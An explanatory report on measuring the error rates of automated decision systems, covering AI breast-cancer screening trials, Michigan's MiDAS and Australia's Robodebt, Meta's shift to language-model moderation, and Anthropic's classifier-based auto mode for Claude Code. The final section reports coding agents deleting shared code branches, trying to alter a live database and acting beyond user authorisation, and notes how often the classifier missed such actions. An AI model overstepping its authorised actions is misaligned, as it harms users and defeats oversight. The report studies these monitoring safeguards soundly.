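MASAI does not establish how many cancers would be missed if the last reader were removed too. If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, the AI group would have needed about two thirds fewer readings and missed 6 of its 244 screen-detected cancers. But those 6 are only the ones that a single radiologist found while knowing that the score was low. Gommers said in a statement quoted by The Straits Times that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

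Eisemann and colleagues modelled this step for Germany, where the software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. If nobody had read those, detection would have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, compared with 17.6% higher when people read everything. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group, or one in about 7,700, and 25 in the control group, or one in about 4,300. The tag may have made readers less attentive, though the numbers are small and the radiologists had chosen which examinations to read with AI.

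A Spanish study of 31,301 women tested a method in which AI alone clears low-risk images and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it cut the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Call-backs also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. The higher detection rate does not show that the unread images were safe to skip, because extra cancers found in the images radiologists read can outnumber cancers missed in the others. Only follow-up of the women cleared by AI, including their interval cancers, can measure how many were missed. The researchers say such a programme would also need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world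 setting*.

In Britain's much larger EDITH trial, a person reads every image. The trial plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). It will compare double reading with AI as the second reader and with a method like MASAI's. The trial looks for at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and allows at most two more call-backs per 1,000. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that recruitment has started in Cambridge. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, with a final analysis after more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening. British women wait three years between screenings, compared with two at most in Sweden, so a missed cancer has longer to grow.

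## Benefit decisions automated without a trial stage: Michigan and Australia

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated its fraud decisions in one step, whereas breast screening programmes have spent years testing whether software can replace one of the two people who read each mammogram. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for claimants who seemed to have been overpaid, decided whether they had committed fraud and collected the debts. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

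Australia's government made a similar change from 2015, with a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Both systems applied fixed rules and did not learn from data, so neither was AI in the usual sense. They are still relevant to AI data systems, because an organisation that hands over a decision to any kind of software has to find out how often the answers are wrong. Fixed rules are easier to check than a neural network, since anyone can read them before launch. But they give no confidence score, so neither system could flag the cases it was likely to get wrong.

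### How MiDAS decided

A 2020 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, sets out the steps.

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's records and a claim.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If the claimant did not reply in time, or chose certain answers, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did so even if the claimant said that the false information was unintentional.
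4. It issued a demand for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

The highest penalty turned a $6,000 overpayment into a $30,000 debt, as Gerdes (2016) points out in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*.

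Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no rule for telling a lie from a mistake. Instead, it relied heavily on people's failure to answer the agency's questionnaires. People had many reasons not to reply, especially as some cases went back to 2007, according to Government Technology. Two of the people who sued said they had moved before the questionnaires arrived. Another admitted deleting the agency's emails because she had stopped claiming benefits.

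The second fault was in the evidence. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. When an employer gave no weekly figures, the agency divided the quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned $9,100 in the first seven weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six, would be recorded as earning $700 in each of the 13 weeks. Their truthful reports of no earnings would then look like lies. In one real case, the agency recorded wages of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. It demanded repayment of $4,706 in benefits and a penalty of $18,824.

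### What the agency found when it looked again

In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The table's figures come from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the numbers of reversals are calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the finding | Findings | Reversed | Share reversed |
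|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from the first batch of reviews. The agency found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that batch, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 85% rate is the better estimate because it covers all unappealed findings that the computer made alone.

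The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud, although the heavy penalties were for fraud.

The review is also an imperfect reference standard, because the agency was judging its own work. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of these claimants may have committed fraud that it could no longer prove. But reviewers may have left other findings in place only because they could not reach the claimant.

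### When fraud is rare

Even a test much better than MiDAS can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose an agency screens a million claims, 2% of them fraudulent, with a test that catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

- Fraudulent claims flagged: 90% of 20,000 = 18,000.
- Honest claims flagged: 5% of 980,000 = 49,000.
- Precision: 18,000 / 67,000, or about 27%.

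The test gives the right answer on 94.9% of all claims, yet almost three quarters of the people it flags are honest. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so the test wrongly flags more honest claims than it catches fraudulent ones, even though its error rate on honest claims is small. The proportion of claims that are fraudulent, called the base rate, matters as much as the quality of the test.

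| Base rate of fraud | True accusations | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |

At a base rate of 2%, the test would reach 90% precision only if it wrongly flagged no more than 2,000 honest claims, or about 0.2% of them. Few tests based on mismatched wage records are likely to be that accurate. An agency can still use the weaker test to decide which claims to investigate, but it needs much more evidence before it punishes anyone.

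A failure to reply strengthens that evidence only if guilty people are less likely to reply than honest ones. Suppose the agency writes to all 67,000 people, and 60% of the fraudulent claimants and 60% of the honest ones fail to reply. It would find 10,800 fraudulent claimants and 29,400 honest ones guilty, and precision would still be 27%.

### Whether a person would have been enough

Investigators had looked at those 22,589 cases in Michigan, and 44% of the findings were still reversed as wrong or unsupported. This suggests that having a human make the final decision would not have been enough there. Many people nevertheless drew the lesson that a human should have made it, and some laws now give people a right to a human decision.

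One reason is that staff followed the same rules as MiDAS. The court found that both applied decision trees that required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to respond. Staff also relied on the same averaged wages. In May 2017, when the agency had reviewed about half of the cases that involved staff, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In another 7.5%, the agency received relevant information after its decision but did not consider it until the review.

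Suppose investigators in the invented example phone the claimants and employers behind the 67,000 flagged claims, and clear 80% of the honest claimants and confirm 95% of the fraud. That leaves 17,100 true accusations and 9,800 false ones, so precision rises from 27% to 64%. If they instead reapply the rule that flagged the claims, they will confirm all 67,000 and precision will stay at 27%.

"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. In several of the court files, an employee opened the case and the computer then moved it from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds. For one claimant, this happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. But in another file, employees' names appear beside every relevant step except one, and the claimant still won her appeal in 2017.

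The 85% and 44% rates do not measure how much the investigators helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. A case with a reply to investigate, for instance, differs from one without. People may have prevented many errors, but almost 10,000 findings were still reversed in cases that a person had handled.

The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised it to have examiners review the system's recommended decisions. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the system. CSG also urged the agency to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Under those conditions, a low override rate would have been weak evidence that the recommendations were right.

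### Shutting it off and paying people back

Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees for fraud and that the agency ignored him. The court's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* also reports that the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, stopped the automatic fraud findings around August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, a US Department of Labor official told her that automated systems may not make such findings. She disputed this, but in November the department formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

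In a February 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to keep several changes it had made since the shutdown. Trained staff would review every potential fraud case, notices would go out by post as well as email, and collection would wait until any appeal was over. The agency also agreed to use wage records it could match to particular weeks, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). This last change addressed a fault that human review alone had not fixed.

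Compensation took much longer. The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Gilman reports that the case ended in a $20 million settlement, and that two contractors paid a total of $180,000 in the *Cahoo* case. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against Geskey and Moffet-Massey. It reasoned that the remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

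### Robodebt

In Australia, people on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the government spread annual income evenly over the fortnights and used the result as proof of what people had earned in each one. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

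Staff had previously examined such discrepancies and could ask employers for records. Robodebt removed most of these checks and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, often with payslips several years old. If they did not respond, the averaged figure stood. Gilman finds that Michigan shifted the burden of proof in the same way.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

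### Which stage would have caught which fault

A shadow test would have exposed the errors caused by income averaging in both countries. Michigan could have run MiDAS on a few hundred live discrepancies while investigators decided the same cases from weekly pay records. Australia could have compared averaged income with payslips. The Michigan test would also have shown that MiDAS was classifying mistakes as fraud, if the investigators had spoken to claimants and had not used the system's decision trees.

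The rule about unanswered questionnaires needed a different test, because a shadow test that sends none cannot show who would fail to reply. The agency could have sent questionnaires to a small group, taken no action against those who did not reply, and phoned them to find out why.

An audit sample would have revealed the scale of the problem within weeks of the launch. If 85% of findings are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain 17 wrong ones on average. That result would give a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97% for the true error rate. A few days of phone calls would have produced enough evidence to stop the system, whereas trials of screening for rare cancers require tens of thousands of women.

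Appeals were a clear but late warning. The state's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In the rest, they reversed, dismissed or modified the finding, or sent the case back. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, four months before the shutdown.

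People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 92% could not be applied to everyone. But it was a mistake to treat unappealed findings as correct, because the later review reversed 70% of them. Only 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total, ended in an appeal, so an agency that counted only successful appeals as errors would have put its error rate at 7% at most.

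The agency relied on this silence in court too. When people filed for bankruptcy, Gerdes writes, the agency could argue that an unchallenged finding was final and that the bankruptcy court had to accept it as proof of fraud. Several judges rejected this argument because the agency had held no hearing. One judge noted that nothing in the record showed whether the examiner had considered the claimant's answers.

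Even people who appealed on time could lose money before their cases were resolved. Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case, used the agency's website to challenge a $19,910 bill. The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 and declared its findings void that September.

### Money as a measure of success

In August 2015, the month the automatic findings stopped, state officials were crediting MiDAS with saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). Gilman reports that the state's annual income from penalties had risen from $3 million to $69 million. That increase could have come from better detection, more false accusations or both, and the total does not show which.

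The penalty made the measure worse, because an honest $1,000 mistake brought in $1,000 if the agency classified it correctly and up to $5,000 if it called the mistake fraud.

In the invented example, suppose each of the 67,000 people accused pays $5,000. The agency collects $335 million, of which $245 million comes from honest people. If the test flags 10% of honest claims instead of 5%, the agency's income rises by $245 million while precision falls from 27% to about 16%. An agency that judged the test by the money it brought in would prefer the worse version.

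Refunds are a poor measure of the harm as well. In the partial review of May 2017, only 13% of the reversed cases led to a refund, often because the agency had never collected the penalty. Those people still carried a large debt and a record of fraud. Gilman gives two figures for the number of people who went bankrupt, more than 1,000 and more than 11,000. A more useful measure would count only money from findings that hold up in a random audit, and subtract the cost of appeals, refunds and damages.

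## Meta's move from human moderators to language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes posts and disables accounts that break its rules. In March 2026 it began handing more of these decisions from human moderators to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Unlike Michigan's unemployment agency, Meta said publicly what a model must achieve before taking over decisions. But Meta runs the tests itself and has published only a few results, so outsiders cannot check whether the models passed.

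Software already made most of the removals. The automated shares below are calculated from EU figures for the first half of 2025 in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 10,881,509 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 2,699,160 | 94% |
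| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 453,083 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 199,250 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 75,997 | 11% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 19,339,681 | 81% |

The older tools limit how fast an account can post, match new posts against copies of removed ones, and use trained classifiers to judge the rest. A classifier can leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a moderator. People still made most removals for bullying and threats, where the meaning of a post often depends on who is speaking to whom. Meta is now giving language models work that the older tools had left to people, so the high automated share for spam is not evidence that the models will do it well.

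### The published criterion

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only once it has consistently done better than the current methods. A move to "AI-first enforcement" requires better results in all of Meta's tests. The experienced reviewers are therefore the reference standard, and the model has to beat the existing mix of ordinary moderators and older software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used much the same design when it scored its model and its coders against experts.

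People still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the decisions with the highest stakes. Meta's two examples of such decisions are the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account and legally required reports to the police. Meta does not promise that a person will decide an appeal over a single post.

Meta does not say how many tests there are, which measures they use or how long a model must do better to count as consistent. It says every model must meet accuracy benchmarks, but gives no numbers. It does not say what results would make it return work to people. Meta says it can quickly adjust or refine a deployed model that gets worse.

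The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, responded within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw large potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in less common languages and less exposure of moderators to disturbing material. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results, show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and regularly audit their actual performance. They want independent oversight whether people or AI systems do the moderating.

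### The pace of the handover

In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a transition "over the next few years". By March 2026, Meta planned to use fewer outside moderation companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review. Meta expected the models to handle about 90% of the work for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

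The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, another summary of the same report, says the first half was replaced in 2025. That is unlikely, because Meta was still saying in December 2025 that it was testing the new models. The 90% figure also applies only to certain types of content, which neither summary specifies.

If the models have not met the results-based criterion for some type of content by December, Meta will have to miss its target date or relax the criterion. The Financial Times' sources said Meta was hurrying in order to save billions of dollars and help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says the models improve quality.

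During the move, Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had been using for moderation, to its own model, Muse Spark. By Meta's criterion, Muse Spark should have to pass the tests itself, because Gemini's results do not carry over to it. Meta has not said which model its published results describe.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. It has not published the human error rate, so the first figure could mean a fall from 10% to 8.7% or from 30% to 26.1%. It also has not published the size of the sample, the languages covered or the mix of posts.

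What counts as a mistake also matters, because a moderator can remove a harmless post or leave up one that breaks the rules. In a hypothetical test, people and a model judge the same 10,000 posts, 1,000 of which break the rules.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 700 | 770 |
| Violations missed | 300 | 230 |
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 118 |
| All mistakes | 400 | 348 |

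The model finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes, but it removes 18% more harmless posts. Meta's models are removing fewer harmless posts than people did if Meta counts only wrongful removals as mistakes, but they could be removing more if it also counts missed violations.

The results for sexual solicitation are more impressive. Meta says that its systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. But the systems may have caught more because they can scan far more posts than people have time to read. A fair comparison would give both the same posts. As with the 13%, Meta gives no baseline for the 60%.

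Two other results provide even less information about accuracy. One system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught, but Meta does not say how many legitimate messages it blocked. In another area, user reports of accounts posing as celebrities fell by 80%. Fewer reports probably mean fewer impostors, but the figure does not show how many genuine accounts the system removed.

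Meta chose which of these results to publish. In May 2025 it had claimed only that language models were beating human performance "for select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). The later claim is an average, so large gains in a few areas could raise it even if other areas got worse.

### Errors in one language

The same can happen with languages. Suppose people and a model each make 10,000 moderation decisions in three languages.

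| Language | Decisions | Errors: people | Errors: model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 640 (8%) |
| Spanish | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 135 (9%) |
| Amharic | 500 | 50 (10%) | 95 (19%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 870 (8.7%) |

The model makes 13% fewer errors overall, but almost twice as many in Amharic. Meta requires it to do better in all tests, and it would fail that requirement only if one of the tests measured errors in Amharic separately.

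An ordinary audit could miss the problem too. Only about 50 of every 1,000 decisions are in Amharic, so a random sample would contain too few examples, as with rare injury codes.

Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. These figures don't measure how accurate the models are in each language.

The training data may make the differences between languages worse. heise online reports that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. These are probably better examples than first decisions, because someone had looked at each post again. But they come only from disputes that reached a reviewer, and languages with fewer users probably have fewer of them. If reviewers often misread an expression in one dialect, the models will learn that mistake, just as a shared error among injury coders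 would pass to the Bureau's model. Experienced reviewers who share the misreading will then mark the models' answers as correct.

An average can also hide the experience of a political or national group. Hamit (2026), in *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content*, describes 3,520 complaints that 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, collected between 2021 and 2025. Only 32.5% involved an identifiable violation of Meta's rules. This suggests that past decisions about Palestinian content are risky training data. The complaints do not show how well the new models perform, because they came from people who sought help and nearly all of the period was before the handover.

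### Complaints from staff and users

Employees who spoke to the Financial Times in June said Meta was moving too fast, with too little oversight and too few measures of performance. They said the models still blocked or hid harmless posts. Meta rejected the criticism.

In November, several employees told The Guardian that Meta had cut some moderation teams to half or a third of their former size, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). They said the AI often misread context, especially in languages other than English, and that because it worked fast, each mistake affected more users. It had also become much harder for users to reach anyone who could reverse a decision.

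Even Meta's staff may not know why a post disappeared. The language models work alongside older algorithms, and thousands of changing factors affect how these rank and classify posts, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Some employees suspected political influence on the algorithms but said it was hard to verify. Meta called claims of political bias baseless and said that most account removals in Brazil, one of the countries involved in the dispute, followed court orders or election rules. It also repeated its 13% and 10% figures and said that users can appeal.

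The employees were anonymous and gave no error counts, so their accounts do not show how common mistakes are. The accounts are better evidence about staffing, which employees can see for themselves. Meta's averages do not address the complaint about languages other than English.

Users have complained mostly about lost accounts. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation, describes a couple in Portugal who taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud in March, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

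Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts in the investigation. If so, those bans are not evidence against the language models. They still raise doubts about how Meta handles appeals. The Next Web reports that an automated system rejected the couple's, while Meta says people make the final decision when it disables an account.

The Oversight Board heard similar complaints in its first case on a permanent account ban. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (Oversight Board, 2026) reports more than 750 public comments, many from people who believed that no human had considered their appeal. Users cannot see who decided their appeals, so they may sometimes be wrong. The Board wants Meta to tell users what part automation played, let them explain in writing why they are appealing, and prioritize human review in borderline cases.

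### Why the count of takedowns is not an error rate

Repro Uncensored (2025), a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025, up from 81 the year before. Many news reports on the November complaints compared the 210 with 657 account takedowns in the first half of 2026. According to Infobae, the 657 were incidents on all platforms in 44 countries, and 514 of them were on Meta's platforms. The 2025 total also included severe restrictions and shadow bans, which make an account harder to find without telling its owner.

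Even 514 incidents in six months is about five times the 2025 rate. But nobody knows how many correct decisions Meta made over the same period, or how many wrongful ones never reached the group. More people may also have reported their cases after The Guardian covered the group's work in December 2025. If wrongful takedowns fell from 10,000 to 8,700 while the proportion reported to the group rose from 2% to 6%, the group's count would still rise from 200 to 522.

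Some of the recorded takedowns may also have been correct, and the group cannot tell which ones a language model caused. The count is a good reason to investigate further, especially because many of the accounts provided information about abortion or sexual health. The group also recorded 296 cases with a reported appeal. Only 98 of them had a documented reply, and it is not known whether people wrote the replies.

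### Appeals as a measure

A company might use successful appeals to estimate how often its models are wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes figures on appealed and restored content, but these figures depend on how many people appeal and who reviews the appeals.

Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the users appeal. A human reviewer restores 80 of the posts. If the model reviews the appeals instead and mostly repeats its first decisions, it might restore only five. Successful appeals would fall by 94%, even though the number of wrongful removals had not changed. They would also fall if users stopped appealing because nobody replied, but as in Michigan, a decision that nobody appeals may still be wrong. A company that judged its models by successful appeals could therefore improve its score by making its appeals process worse.

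Independent appeals avoid having a model check its own decisions, but they cover only the cases that someone chooses to appeal. EU users can take disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions are not binding on the platforms. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. When users complained that a platform had left hate speech up, the centre overturned 61% of Facebook's decisions and 74% of Instagram's, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. Users thought these cases were worth pursuing, so the error rate among all reported posts is probably much lower.

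### Audits, prevalence and EU reports

Audits sample content whether or not anyone has complained. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how people at the company label samples of the content it has acted on, to estimate how much of it actually broke the rules. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement.

In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Wrongful removals on Instagram therefore fell from nearly 13% of all removals to about 8% while Meta was shifting more of the work to language models. This is the best published evidence that the shift has not made removals less accurate.

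Meta's precision figure is still an average over very different decisions. Spam made up 46% of Facebook's removals in the EU in early 2025, so a global figure could stay high while decisions on threats or hate speech got worse. Meta does not break precision down by language or by the system that made the decision. It also defines precision for content, but many of the complaints concern accounts. Averages over time can hide problems too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

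Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. Most posts are never at risk of removal, so this percentage would be small even if many removals were wrong. When Meta first gave the figure, about one removal in ten was a mistake.

Precision does not measure how many violations moderators miss. In the Oversight Board's case, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed with the permanent ban but criticised the delay.

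Prevalence, an estimate of how much violating content people still encounter, gives some idea of what moderators miss. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. Prevalence therefore depends partly on what people post. A platform could also reduce it to zero by removing everything, so it needs to appear alongside precision.

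Meta is also changing how it measures prevalence. It said in March that AI would help measure prevalence from its next reports, and the fall in nudity appears in the first report after that, so some of the fall could come from the new method. If similar models moderate posts and measure prevalence, they may also miss the same violations. For example, if the models don't recognise a new slur, posts containing it will stay up and be missing from the count.

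The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy indicators and possible error rates for automated moderation, with accuracy broken down by official EU language. This could reveal a problem in Greek or Danish that a global average would hide, but platforms do not have to report accuracy for other languages, such as Arabic or Amharic. The figures are also only as reliable as the company's method of finding errors, so a rate based on successful appeals has all the weaknesses of appeals.

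A better check would be a separate random sample for each language, labelled by people who cannot see the model's answer. If about 10% of removals are wrong, Meta could estimate precision in one language to within two percentage points by labelling 900 removals. Fifty languages would require 45,000 labels, or 90,000 if two people judged every item. Meta would also have to sample posts it left up to find missed violations. It would need to publish the results so that outsiders could judge whether a model had met the criterion in each language.

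## Anthropic's replacement of approval prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more evidence for its handover than Meta has, including some sample sizes and failures. Its coding agent, Claude Code, takes a task description from a developer, then reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer until it finishes. A command can do damage that never shows up in the finished code, so by default the agent used to stop and ask the developer before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic handed most of these approvals to a classifier, a second AI system that reviews the agent's actions.

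### From asking to blocking

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users could previously approve actions one by one, confine the agent to a sandbox (an isolated area with limited access), or turn the prompts off. Sandboxes took work to maintain, and turning the prompts off left no protection. In incidents the company logged, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, and another tried to alter a live database.

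The new arrangement, auto mode, works like this.

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them later.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including most commands and web requests. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flags.
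4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision.

In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a session would need about 5,000 actions to reach 20 false blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. When the prompts return, the user has reason to investigate, because it probably means that the agent has kept trying something dangerous or that the classifier has misunderstood the task.

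Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for Team customers (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). From 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already chosen another setting (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). On 22 October, the company added that most other Claude apps would follow a week later on the same plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by other programs, and those using a configuration for US health data, still began with manual approval.

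### What users had already done

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before the default changed. In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

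Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and interrupting it instead of approving each action. The data only partly support this, because they do not show whether the people who turned approvals off were the ones who interrupted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions steer the work more than they prevent harm, and they cannot undo a command that has already deleted something. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

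By June, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Auto mode adds a check to those sessions, but it removes one for a developer who reads every prompt. Anthropic made the same distinction at launch, when it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement" for careful review of high-stakes systems. It still recommends that people review major changes to live systems themselves.

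### The test with planted commands

Users approve 97% of prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. But a high approval rate, like a low override rate, can also mean that nearly every request was harmless. Judging the reviewers requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands. The figures in the table are calculated from the published totals.

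| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If each command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Those six were 5% of the commands the classifier missed.

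With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points, but the setting may have affected it more. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own files are at risk. However, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful.

Interpreting the classifier's 89% also requires its rate of false blocks, which Anthropic does not give for this experiment. The 0.4% comes from a separate test of an earlier version. That version also did worse on real cases, missing 17% (about nine) of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.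 In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

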